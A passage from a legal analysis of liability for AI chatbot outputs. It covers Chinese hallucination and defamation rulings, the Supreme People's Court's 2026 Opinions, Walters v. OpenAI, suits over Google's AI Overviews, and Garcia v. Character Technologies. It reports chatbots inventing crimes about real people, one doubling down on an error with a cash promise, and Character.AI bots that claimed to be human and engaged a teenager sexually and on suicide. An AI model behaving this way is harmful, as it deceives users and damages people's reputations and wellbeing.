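In a comment published with Song and Wu's account, Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade tribunal, added that no output is fully reproducible. But reproducibility is partly a design choice, since the user in Li v. Liu could regenerate a picture exactly.

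### The precautions that were enough

Liang claimed that he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the answer and enforcing his rights. These losses are purely financial. If the chatbot had damaged his reputation or property, that alone might have shown that the conduct was unlawful. For purely financial losses, the court held that the company acted unlawfully only if it breached a duty of care. The court divided that duty into three parts.

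| Duty | Standard | What the company had done |
|---|---|---|
| Keep out content that the law prohibits | Strict review | Not in dispute, since a wrong campus is not prohibited content |
| Tell users about the service's limits | Conspicuous notices, and timely warnings where major interests are at stake | Displayed notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface |
| Make the answers reasonably reliable | Technical measures common in the industry | Used retrieval and several layers of safeguards |

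Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, writes in another comment on the case that the duty to keep out illegal content is a duty of result, so the output itself is proof that the provider was at fault. The duty to reduce errors is a duty of means, so a claimant has to show that the provider made too little effort.

The court found support for the lighter duty in the Interim Measures, which require providers to take effective measures to "improve" accuracy, not to guarantee it. It also considered checking every answer technically impossible, because users can ask a general chatbot about anything. According to CTILS, a provider's measures must bring its service up to the "average market level". The court would expect more of services for healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship.

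The company had better evidence of its efforts than of their results. It had completed the required national security filings and assessments, but these are weak evidence that a chatbot gives accurate information about university campuses. Its use of retrieval is more relevant, but the published accounts do not explain why retrieval failed to prevent an answer that the university's own website contradicted. The full judgment was still not public in February 2026.

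The warnings are also less convincing than the court found them. A notice that answers may be inaccurate helps a user decide whether to check them, but it helps less when the chatbot then insists on the error and offers money if it is wrong. A Munich court gave little weight to Google's similar argument about its AI Overviews, though that case concerned the people described in the false statements, not the user who read them.

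### Why Liang would have lost anyway

Liang offered no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or had spent anything. The court also found that the false answer had not materially affected the decision about where to apply, so it had not caused any loss.

The plaintiff's own diligence made causation difficult to prove. He had challenged the chatbot's answer and then found the correct information himself, so the false answer had not deceived him for long. A family that believed the answer and missed another university's deadline would have had a much stronger case on causation, but it would still have had to show that the company was careless.

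The claim would therefore have failed even if the company had taken no precautions. This makes the ruling weaker authority on the duty of care, because the court did not need its reasoning on that duty to reach the result. CTILS also considers it an open question what safeguards a court would require if a hallucination caused mental harm or death.

### When the false answer concerns someone else

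The courts in Nanjing reached the opposite result in what Chinese media called the country's first defamation case over a large AI model. In September 2024 the lawyer Li Xiaoliang searched for his own name on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Its AI answer showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe next to a false statement that he had been sentenced to three years in prison. He sent Baidu a formal letter and complained repeatedly by telephone, but the false claims never completely disappeared, according to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026).

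Baidu argued that hallucinations are unforeseeable accidents of an early technology and that the law should treat a technology provider as neutral, but it lost both at trial and on appeal. Workers' Daily's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026) reports that the appeal court regarded Baidu as the producer and publisher of the answer, because its system had gathered and processed the information and displayed it publicly. Baidu therefore had a higher duty to review the content. The lawyer obtained a written apology but no money. The courts took into account the early stage of the technology and the steps Baidu had taken afterwards.

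The two results are compatible. Liang was a user who could check a private answer before acting on it, whereas the lawyer could not warn everyone who searched for his name. Baidu had also received complaints, and the lawyer claimed damage to his reputation, which Chinese law protects more strongly than purely financial interests.

The Nanjing case, however, shows that illegal content is hard to separate from mere errors. An invented conviction is an error, produced in much the same way as an invented campus, but it is also unlawful because it damages someone's reputation. If the strict duty covers invented convictions, a provider is at fault as soon as its model generates one. Otherwise, liability depends on the precautions the provider took or on what it did after a complaint. The Supreme People's Court has since made the complaint the usual starting point for liability.

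### Fault as the general rule

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (2026) issued its *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law*, which contain 24 provisions. China has no general AI statute, so the court drew on existing laws such as the Civil Code and the Copyright Law.

Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinions are a judicial policy document, not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation, and that they create no new law. They still carry considerable practical authority because they come from the country's highest court and guide judges on how to apply existing law. A provider that ignored them would take a serious risk, even though it could not technically break them.

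Article 3 requires fault, which the claimant has to prove, unless a law expressly provides for strict liability or presumes fault. Where a law presumes fault, the defendant has to prove that it was careful.

When judging fault, courts should consider how and where someone uses the system, how autonomous it is, how transparent the technology and the information about it are, and how serious and widespread the risks are. They should also consider the precautions that developers and providers took, what was technically possible, and how far a user who infringes with AI could foresee and control the damage.

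The Opinions don't assign fixed weights to these factors, but the factors help distinguish between services. A chatbot that only answers questions about universities leaves the user to decide where to apply. If a more autonomous system also submitted the application, a mistake could take effect before anyone noticed it, so its provider should have to take more care.

AI in physical form, such as a self-driving car, follows different rules. Sun (2026), a law professor in Xi'an, explains in the commentary *规则转译* that product liability covers it because it can directly injure people and damage property. Generative AI mainly produces information. This distinction is less convincing when a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, since the patient's injury is just as physical.

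### Liability after a complaint

Article 7 covers generated content that violates someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights. The provider is liable for the resulting damage if the person notifies it and it does not promptly take the necessary measures, such as stopping the output. The notice must include initial evidence of the violation and the person's real identity. *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) reports that providers can avoid paying compensation by acting promptly.

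This extends the rule for online platforms to text that no user wrote. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026) reports that the drafters saw strong similarities between generative AI and earlier online services. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, justified this to the broadcaster CCTV by saying that providers cannot predict what everyone will enter or examine every answer in advance, but can act once they know about a problem (*AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？*, 2026).

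Zhou's reason is a good argument against a duty to screen every answer, but a weaker one for treating a provider like a host. If a user posts a lie on a forum, the victim can sue that user for the damage done before the complaint. The victim may have nobody to sue except the provider if a chatbot generates the false statement in answer to an innocent question.

Complaints are also harder for a model provider to act on than for a host. A forum can delete the post, but a model can repeat the same false claim of a conviction in many wordings. The provider may need to block the name and accusation from appearing together without blocking legitimate questions about the person.

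Article 7 leaves open some liability for providers before a complaint. The court's adjudication committee, which reviewed the draft, said that judges may also use the "red flag" rule in Article 1197 of the Civil Code. Under that rule, an online service that knew or should have known about a user's infringement can be liable without notice. The Opinions contain no separate article on this. Because the rule's wording concerns infringement by users, it fits a deliberate smear better than a spontaneous hallucination.

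Baidu would probably have lost under Article 7 too, because the false claims remained after the lawyer complained. If a provider corrected a false report of a conviction within an hour of the first complaint, the Nanjing court's reasoning about a publisher's duty of review might still support liability, whereas Article 7 would apparently protect the provider from paying compensation.

A user who deliberately induces a model to generate harmful content is liable for the damage. If someone instructs a chatbot to write a fake news report accusing a neighbour of theft and then circulates it, the neighbour can sue that person. The neighbour can also sue the provider if the provider receives a complaint and does not stop the output or block the prompts. The article requires malicious inducement, so a user would not be liable under it merely for asking an ordinary question that produced a false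 accusation.

Victims who cannot wait for a full trial can ask for an injunction under Article 8. They need evidence of a violation that would cause hard-to-repair damage. The court can then order the user to stop and the provider to take measures.

### Training records and the unanswered copyright questions

Li Jian, the head of the court's intellectual property division, described the procedure for copyright disputes with AI developers in China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). The copyright owner first has to show that the model generated the disputed output and that the output is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about where the training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model operates. It may also have to support its explanation with scientific theory.

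This division is sensible because an illustrator can show two matching pictures but cannot search a company's training data. It also gives developers a reason to keep good records. A developer that never trained on the illustrator's work can use its records to prove it, and without records any developer has little to support its denial. The records could hurt a developer that did copy the work, but destroying them would leave it without a defence.

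Someone in Liang's position gets no equivalent help. The duty to produce training evidence appears in the copyright provisions, but a person misled by a chatbot ordinarily has to prove fault, and evidence about retrieval, testing and known errors is just as hard to obtain.

Under Article 12, courts deciding copyright liability should weigh the type of service, the source of the training data, each party's role, the precautions and the profits. These resemble the factors in the Hangzhou Ultraman case. It is no defence that AI generated the copy. A user who knew or should have known of the original is also liable for generating a substantially similar work, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

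Open-source developers receive more favourable treatment and may escape liability if they offer code modules free of charge and disclose what the modules do and their safety risks. Shen Weixing, who heads Tsinghua's institute for intelligent rule of law, said on CCTV's *新闻1+1* (2026) that such developers earn nothing from the code and cannot control what others build with it. This argument is weaker for a developer that gives away a model to attract paying customers to another service.

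Because opinions differed widely during drafting, the court did not decide whether AI-generated content can have copyright or how the law should treat training on protected works without permission. The drafters plan to guide lower courts with reference cases and answers on an internal question service for judges, then write rules once they have more experience. Li v. Liu therefore remains persuasive on authorship, but a court can still take another view.

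### Whether common practice is good enough

Suppose an extra check on answers about university admissions would cost a provider 2 million yuan a year and prevent 5 million in losses to its users, but no competitor uses one. Under strict liability, the provider would save money by adding the check, because it would otherwise have to compensate the users. If the law requires only what is common in the industry, adding the check would cost the provider 2 million yuan without reducing its liability.

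The provider may even have a reason to delay adopting the check. Once enough companies use it, it becomes common practice, and courts can expect it from everyone. An industry can therefore limit its legal duties by adopting such improvements slowly.

American judges faced this problem in 1932, when a tugboat owner pointed out that few tugs carried the radio receivers that would have warned of a storm. The federal appeals court in New York held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. The Hangzhou court's reference to an average market level does not clearly allow for that possibility.

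The factors listed in Article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's guidance include both the precautions that were technically possible and those the company took. A claimant could therefore argue that a cheap and effective check was necessary even though competitors did not use it. This is a better standard than common practice alone, though the claimant would still need technical evidence that the check was feasible.

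Providers have other reasons to improve, since users may prefer a more accurate chatbot and competition among leading companies raises average accuracy. But competition mainly rewards improvements that users notice. Liang discovered the invented campus because he checked the university's website, and users who never check cannot tell which chatbot makes fewer such errors.

Xiao Wan replies that strict liability could have a "chilling effect" while the technology is young. A fault rule lets judges raise the standard gradually as they learn what providers can reasonably do. The Supreme People's Court also wanted to avoid excessive liability at this stage. Its president, Zhang Jun, had already told the national legislature in March that the courts had allowed a "margin for error" in innovation (Dang, 2026, *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care*).

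The concern about innovation is reasonable for errors that no affordable precaution would prevent, but it does not justify excusing a provider that omits a cheap precaution. It is also more persuasive for a start-up than for the largest companies. The core of China's AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to People's Court Daily. The newspaper also quotes the adjudication committee's call to restrain developers' and providers' "impulse for profit".

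Chinese scholars disagree about how much the fault rule should protect providers. Cheng praises the Hangzhou court for setting different standards for different duties, and Shen compares clear rules to a seat belt that lets the industry move faster. In *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, Zhu (2026) would presume fault when a company that processes personal information generates false information about someone. Article 3 of the Opinions partly allows for this, since it preserves any presumption of fault that a law expressly provides.

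Zhu also considers cases where nobody can tell whether the provider or the user caused the error. He would borrow a rule about objects thrown from buildings, which makes the occupants who might have thrown the object share the compensation if the victim cannot identify who did. Applied to AI, the rule would make the provider and the user share the loss. That helps the victim, but it could make an innocent user pay for false output from the model, even though the provider is usually better able to investigate what happened.

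Xu (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, favours low damages. He argues that a provider is typically merely negligent when its model generates a falsehood, and that few people see an answer in a private chat. He would exclude losses that arise when someone spreads the answer further, and would not normally award damages for distress. His reasoning fits a private chat better than an AI answer at the top of a public search page.

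Low damages combined with an average standard of care would give providers little financial reason to prevent errors. Xu's more useful proposal is that, instead of apologizing, the provider send a correction to users who received the false content or publish one on a dedicated page. A correction sent to everyone who had seen the invented conviction might have helped the Nanjing lawyer more than a written apology to him.

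## False statements about people and firms: Walters v. OpenAI and the Google AI Overviews case

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled that OpenAI was not liable for an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented about a radio host. A year later a Munich court ordered Google to stop linking two publishers to subscription scams in its AI Overviews. The claimants in both cases were the subjects of the answers, not the users who received them. They had not accepted the provider's terms, and unlike Liang in Hangzhou they could not protect themselves by checking the answers.

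American law treats such claims as defamation, which covers false statements that damage a reputation. German courts apply personality rights, which protect companies as well as people.

### The accusation against Mark Walters

Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then entered a link to the complaint, and ChatGPT returned a message that it could not read documents online. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary in which Mark Walters, identified as the foundation's treasurer, was accused of embezzling its money.

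Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio show. The real lawsuit did not involve embezzlement. Riehl had a copy of the complaint and realized within 90 minutes that the summary was wrong. The ABA Journal reports that he never published the summary.

Walters sued OpenAI. The court refused to dismiss the case and gave no explanation, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. After the parties gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025. She gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

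### Whether a reader would have believed it

In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the summary that way. OpenAI's terms of use and other notices warned that outputs could be wrong. ChatGPT had also returned messages that it could not open the link and had given a cutoff date for its training data that was before the lawsuit began. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produced fiction, and he admitted that he had not believed the summary.

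The message about the link is much better evidence than the terms of use because it contradicted the summary within the same conversation. A general notice that outputs may be wrong applies equally to correct answers, so it gives a reader little reason to doubt a particular accusation. The law professor Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if such notices are enough to defeat a claim, there is no point in suing over hallucinations.

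A commentary from the think tank AEI defends the result because it encourages companies to disclose their products' flaws. That is true, but a company can easily add a warning to its terms, and the warning doesn't help someone whose employer ignores it. In *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, the lawyer Tedone (2026) also doubts that courts will keep giving warnings so much weight as people come to trust AI more and check it less.

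### What OpenAI knew and what Walters lost

Cason's second reason was that Walters had not proved fault. Georgia law requires proof of at least negligence, which means the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut this.

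Walters argued instead that releasing a chatbot known to make things up was itself negligent. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was, which is strict liability, not negligence. The argument failed because it was so broad, and a narrower one might have done better. For example, Walters could have asked why the model summarised a document right after producing a message that it could not open the file, and whether OpenAI could have trained it not to.

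Goldman points out that OpenAI largely sets its industry's standard, so it will usually meet that standard, while smaller companies may not. The Hangzhou court's reference to an average market level has a similar weakness.

Walters also had to meet a higher standard because he is a public figure. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has required public figures to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The rule is based on the assumption that someone at a newspaper reads an article before printing it, but nobody at OpenAI had read the answer to Riehl. A public figure can therefore almost never prove actual malice over a model's first false answer, unless the developer built the model to defame people. Proving it becomes more realistic after someone has complained,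 which Walters had not done.

Cason's third reason was that Walters had suffered no harm. He conceded under questioning that the output had not damaged him and that he was not seeking compensation for any loss. Georgia law presumes harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but his concession rebutted that presumption. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

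Because Walters's claim was so weak, the ruling is a poor precedent. If readers had believed the accusation and Walters had lost sponsors, the first and third reasons would mostly not have applied.

### Claimants with better evidence than Walters

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it lost customers because of a false claim in Google's search results. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers told them they had seen in a Google search that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. It sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and no ruling on Google's liability appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

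If the company can prove its account, it can show that readers believed the statement and that it suffered a measurable loss. It may also face a lower standard of fault, since a regional contractor is less likely than a radio host to be a public figure, but it would still have to show that Google was careless.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta over its chatbot's claim that he had taken part in the 2021 Capitol riot, and they settled a few months later, in August 2025. That October, he sued Google in Delaware over 22 outputs, including accusations of rape, stalking and a shooting. Google does not argue that any of the accusations are true. It told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate, according to Brittain (2025), *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*.

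On 24 July 2026, Adams (2026), the judge in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case. Google had relied on *Walters*. Adams replied that Cason had ruled after seeing evidence of which warnings Riehl received, whereas Adams did not yet know what warnings Google had shown to whom. She also noted that under Delaware law a plaintiff need not prove that the reader believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory.

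Some of the allegations Adams accepted at this stage are very weak. Starbuck says that Google's AI "admitted" sending falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and having been engineered to damage Google's political opponents. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot that, by his own account, constantly made false statements about him. Adams could not rule out that the chatbot had this information, and Delaware asks only whether a claim is conceivable. But a model can make up a precise number of users just as it can make up a criminal conviction, and nothing suggests that this one could consult Google's records. A trial court should give the "admission" as little weight as the Hangzhou chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan.

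Starbuck's complaints to Google are better evidence of actual malice. He had posted publicly about false statements in 2023 and 2024, and says Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 outputs dates from 14 August. Adams had not seen the letters. If they identified the accusations that Google's AI later repeated, and the responsible people read them and did nothing, Starbuck could have a strong case.

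He must also prove that someone else received the outputs. He says that two people asked him about accusations they had seen, but he has not named them, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that identifying them was "probably our problem". Copyright owners who enter the prompts themselves face a related difficulty, but a copy can infringe even if only their lawyer sees it. His difficulty is greater because a false statement damages his reputation only if someone else reads it.

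A third claimant, James Keene, helped the FBI investigate a suspected serial killer by befriending him in prison. Keene alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women and wrongly cited Wikipedia for part of this. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his claim proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that in his new complaint, filed on 14 October, Keene dates the latest false statements to late September, long after he says he told Google about the error.

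### Section 230 and text that no user wrote

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars American courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user posts that Walters stole money, Walters can sue the user but not Facebook. This protection is broader than the hosting exemptions in Europe and China because it continues after the service learns of the post. It does not cover intellectual property claims, so it plays no part in the American copyright cases.

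AI providers have difficulty showing that somebody else provided the information, because the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. Riehl supplied a link and asked for a summary, and OpenAI's model produced the accusation. OpenAI could argue that the model learnt all its words from other people's texts, but newspaper columnists could make the same argument, and they are still responsible for what they write.

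The Ninth Circuit set out a more useful test in a 2008 ruling on the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, holding that a service loses the protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. If an AI Overview copies a false accusation word for word from a forum, the forum poster supplied the unlawful part, so Google would have a reasonable argument for protection. But if the overview combines an article about a fraud with the name of an innocent company, Google's own system supplied the unlawful part.

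Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated text might fall outside Section 230. The two politicians who wrote the provision, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it does not cover such text. Neither view binds a court, but the companies' behaviour also suggests that the provision does not apply. Section 230 would be a complete defence, yet Google did not include it among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's claim, and Cason ruled for OpenAI without relying on it.

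### Two publishers and other companies' scams

The Munich claimants were a publishing house with 12 brands and one of its subsidiaries. The publisher sells its books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for the shop's name together with *Betrugsmasche* (scam), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious practices, and listed the features of the supposed scam. It also advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A search six days later produced a similar text about phone calls followed by bills for "Premium Gold" packages.

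According to LG München I (2026), the accusations came from a law firm's article that both overviews cited. The article warned about a different business and did not mention the publishers, and none of the other linked pages connected them to that business. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, uses the term "entity conflation" for this kind of error, in which facts that are true of one person or company end up in an answer about another. Keene's complaint seems to describe the same error, with the FBI's informant taking the place of the suspect.

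The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, also by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included an express warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business.

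### Why the overview was Google's own statement

German law distinguishes between direct and indirect interferers. A direct interferer causes the violation itself and must stop, even if it was not at fault. An indirect interferer only contributes to someone else's violation. Search engines are normally indirect interferers, so they have to act only after learning of an obvious violation, but the court classified Google as a direct interferer for three reasons.

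The overview answered the question in its own words and structure. It confirmed the suspicion, sorted the accusations under headings and added advice, none of which the linked pages had done in that form. Only Google could influence the system that produced this text.

The court gave most weight to the fact that the overviews contained accusations found in none of the sources. This reason is also more convincing than the one based on wording, because even a faithful summary uses its own words, and a rule based on wording alone would make Google the speaker of every claim it accurately reports. The invented details counted against Google here, though such details probably helped it in the case about the Balaton dolphins.

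The third reason was that the victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. The publishers had no claim against the law firm, because it had not accused them of anything. And if Google had to act only on obvious violations, a false statement that takes some investigation to disprove could stay online indefinitely. China's guidance on complaints leaves a similar gap.

### Search results, autocomplete and the hosting exemption

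Google relied on two rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In 2018 that court had ruled that search engines did not have to check pages in advance, because nobody could use the internet without search engines and because they have no contact with the people who write the pages. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Ordinary links already make the internet usable, and Google can compare its summary with the sources without contacting anyone. Even a simple check would have shown that the first source did not name the publishers.

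Google also said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence. A less drastic option is to show only the links, without an overview, when a search combines a company's name with a word such as "scam".

In the 2013 autocomplete ruling, the Federal Court of Justice treated suggested search terms as Google's own content but generally required Google to act only after a complaint. The Munich court distinguished AI overviews from autocomplete because a suggestion is part of a question, whereas an overview is an answer. The distinction is sound because someone who sees "scam" suggested beside a company's name learns that other people may have wondered about it, while someone who reads "Yes" in an overview is told that the suspicion is correct.

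The court also refused Google the EU hosting exemption because Google had done more than store other people's information. The exemption might not have helped Google much, since courts can still order an exempt service to end a violation, and the publishers wanted only such an order. The exemption would matter more in a claim for damages.

Despite the classification, the judges said that one might consider requiring Google to check an overview only after a complaint. They left the question open because the publishers had complained twice. Google could cite that passage in a case where the victim sued without complaining to it first.

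### Why links and warnings did not help

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court responded with a rule from press law that a newspaper is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the headlines on a front page. The overview also made sense by itself and gave readers no reason to open the links. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every source.

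This is a better treatment of warnings than the one in Hangzhou, where the court accepted general notices as part of the provider's care. Some warnings could still help Google, because the court in its case stressed that the overview contained no sign that it might be unreliable. Google could argue that a prominent notice would change how readers understand the overview. That argument would be strong if the notice said that no source confirmed a link between the shop and the scam. A standard line about possible mistakes would help Google little, because the shop's potential customers would still have read that it was a scam.

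### What the order covers

The court sorted the accusations into facts and opinions. It treated the claim that the shop was known for dubious practices as an opinion, and German law protects even unreasonable opinions. Google still lost on this point because the opinion rested mainly on the false connection to the other business. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm produced the text and it did not express anyone's conviction.

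Other accusations were statements of fact, such as that the publishers ignored letters and did not unlock digital content after payment. Because these damaged the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that they were true. It produced customer reviews, including some complaints about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service. The court held that anonymous reviews prove little and that rating sites do not check them. Google would probably have been in a better position if the overview had reported that some customers complained instead of presenting their complaints as fact.

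The publishers lost two claims. One was about the statement that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court did not consider the statement damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

The other concerned an accusation that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court found that neither overview contained this accusation, and said it could not prohibit a conclusion that readers drew for themselves. This finding is puzzling because the first overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends by warning readers about a known scam that sells subscriptions and collects debts, in almost exactly those words. Perhaps the judges read the sentence as describing the scam and not the shop, but an ordinary reader would hardly have separated the two.

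For the remaining statements, Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order also applies outside Germany. Google argued that the order was unnecessary because the overviews had since changed. The court disagreed because Google had not given a binding undertaking backed by a penalty, and Google could not rule out that its system would produce the accusations again. Google must pay 80% of the court costs, and each publisher must pay 10%.

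The injunction is interim relief, which the publishers obtained partly with a sworn statement, and a full trial could reach different findings. Google said it would appeal, according to DW, and no appeal decision appears to have been reported by early December. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* lists the injunction as in force. German procedure does not allow appeals over interim injunctions to reach the Federal Court of Justice, so that court could review the dispute only after a full trial.

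### Other German rulings

A Hamburg court held an AI company responsible for a false output before the Munich court did. On 23 September 2025 it issued an injunction against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, over Grok's false statement that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. Grok's answers are easier to treat as the provider's own statements than Google's AI Overviews are, because Grok posts them publicly under its own account on the social network X, with no list of search results beside them.

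Two weeks earlier, a Frankfurt court had rejected a surgeon's claim over an AI Overview. The surgeon relied on competition law, not personality rights. PPC Land reports that the court accepted in principle that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but found that this one was not false. Its comments on liability were therefore unnecessary to the decision. The case still shows that a claimant must first identify a false statement, not just a misleading impression.

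On 12 May 2026, a higher court in Hamm reached a similar view of AI providers' responsibility under unfair competition law. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may therefore first consider responsibility for AI statements in an unfair competition case. Vetrugno sees the German rulings as converging. The courts largely agree that a provider can be responsible for its model's text, but they apply different laws, so they do not yet agree on what a victim has to prove.

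### Why OpenAI won and Google lost

Walters and the Munich case differed in almost every respect besides country, so they are weak evidence that Germany is stricter with AI companies than America is.

| | Walters | Starbuck v. Google | Munich publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Damages | Damages | Order to stop |
| Fault required | Actual malice | Actual malice | None |
| Readers | One journalist, who did not believe it | Disputed | Anyone who ran the search |
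| Earlier complaint | None | Public posts and two letters, according to Starbuck | Letter, email and online form |
| Stage | Summary judgment | Motion to dismiss | Interim injunction |
| Result | OpenAI won | Case continues | Publishers mostly won |

The Munich publishers would have had a much better case than Walters if they had sued in Georgia. They might well have counted as private companies, so negligence would have been enough, and Google's slow response to their complaint would have been good evidence of it. Readers of the overview also received no message like the one Riehl got about the link. Still, the publishers would have needed proof of lost sales or other harm to win much money, and American judges are reluctant to prohibit speech, especially before a trial.

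Walters would have had a better chance in Munich if he had asked only for an order to stop the false statements, because he would not have had to prove fault or financial loss. OpenAI could still have argued that one private answer, which its only reader immediately doubted, did not violate his rights, and that nothing suggested the model would repeat it.

Walters's claim would probably have failed earlier under English law. Tedone notes that a claimant in England must show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult when only one person read the statement and did not believe it. She also considers it unsettled who counts as the publisher of an AI-generated statement.

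The differences between the legal systems matter most when a provider corrects a damaging falsehood as soon as it hears about it. Under China's 2026 guidance, such a provider would apparently not have to pay compensation. In the United States, a private person would have to prove that the provider had been careless before the complaint, and a public figure would almost certainly lose. A German court following the Munich ruling could prohibit the provider from repeating the statement, but it could award damages only if the provider was at fault. The Munich court did not have to decide how much care Google should have taken before anyone complained, because the publishers had not asked for damages.

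## Harm to users: Garcia v. Character Technologies

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the person harmed was the user, whereas Mark Walters and the Munich publishers complained about what a model had told other people. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI heavily for months. The app's chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities. That October, Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida.

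In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she assumed Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before Garcia had to prove the allegations.

### What Garcia alleged

The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises Garcia's complaint. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. He became withdrawn, left his basketball team and did worse at school. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media.

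Garcia objected to the characters' conversations, some of which were sexual or touched on suicide, and to how the company had built the app. The characters imitated human hesitation and displayed the dots that appear when a person is typing, and many insisted that they were real people. According to Garcia, the app did not verify users' ages and gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content.

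Users could create their own characters by entering a name and a description, so the company might have argued that users were responsible for them. Garcia alleged that these characters still depended mostly on the company's programming and training data. Conway did not consider whether Section 230 protected the company, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) points out.

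### The free speech defence

The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech. According to Conway, they argued that users have a right to receive what the chatbots generate and that the company could defend this right for them. She agreed that the company could defend its users' rights. In 1976 the Supreme Court had similarly let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men whom the law barred the seller from serving.

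The defendants also had to show that the outputs are speech. They compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, but Conway thought they had not explained the similarity. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, but left open the possibility of doing so later.

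The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is who is speaking. He suggests that the companies emphasised listeners' rights so they could still deny being publishers in a defamation case. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling. FIRE, a free speech group, argues on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

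The critics are right that outputs should not lose all protection. If they did, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. But the defendants needed more than a finding that outputs are speech, because people can be liable for speech, such as a false accusation of embezzlement. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected the free speech defence of a woman who, as a teenager, had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself, and upheld her manslaughter conviction. Garcia similarly argued that even if the outputs were speech, the First Amendment would not protect outputs this harmful, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

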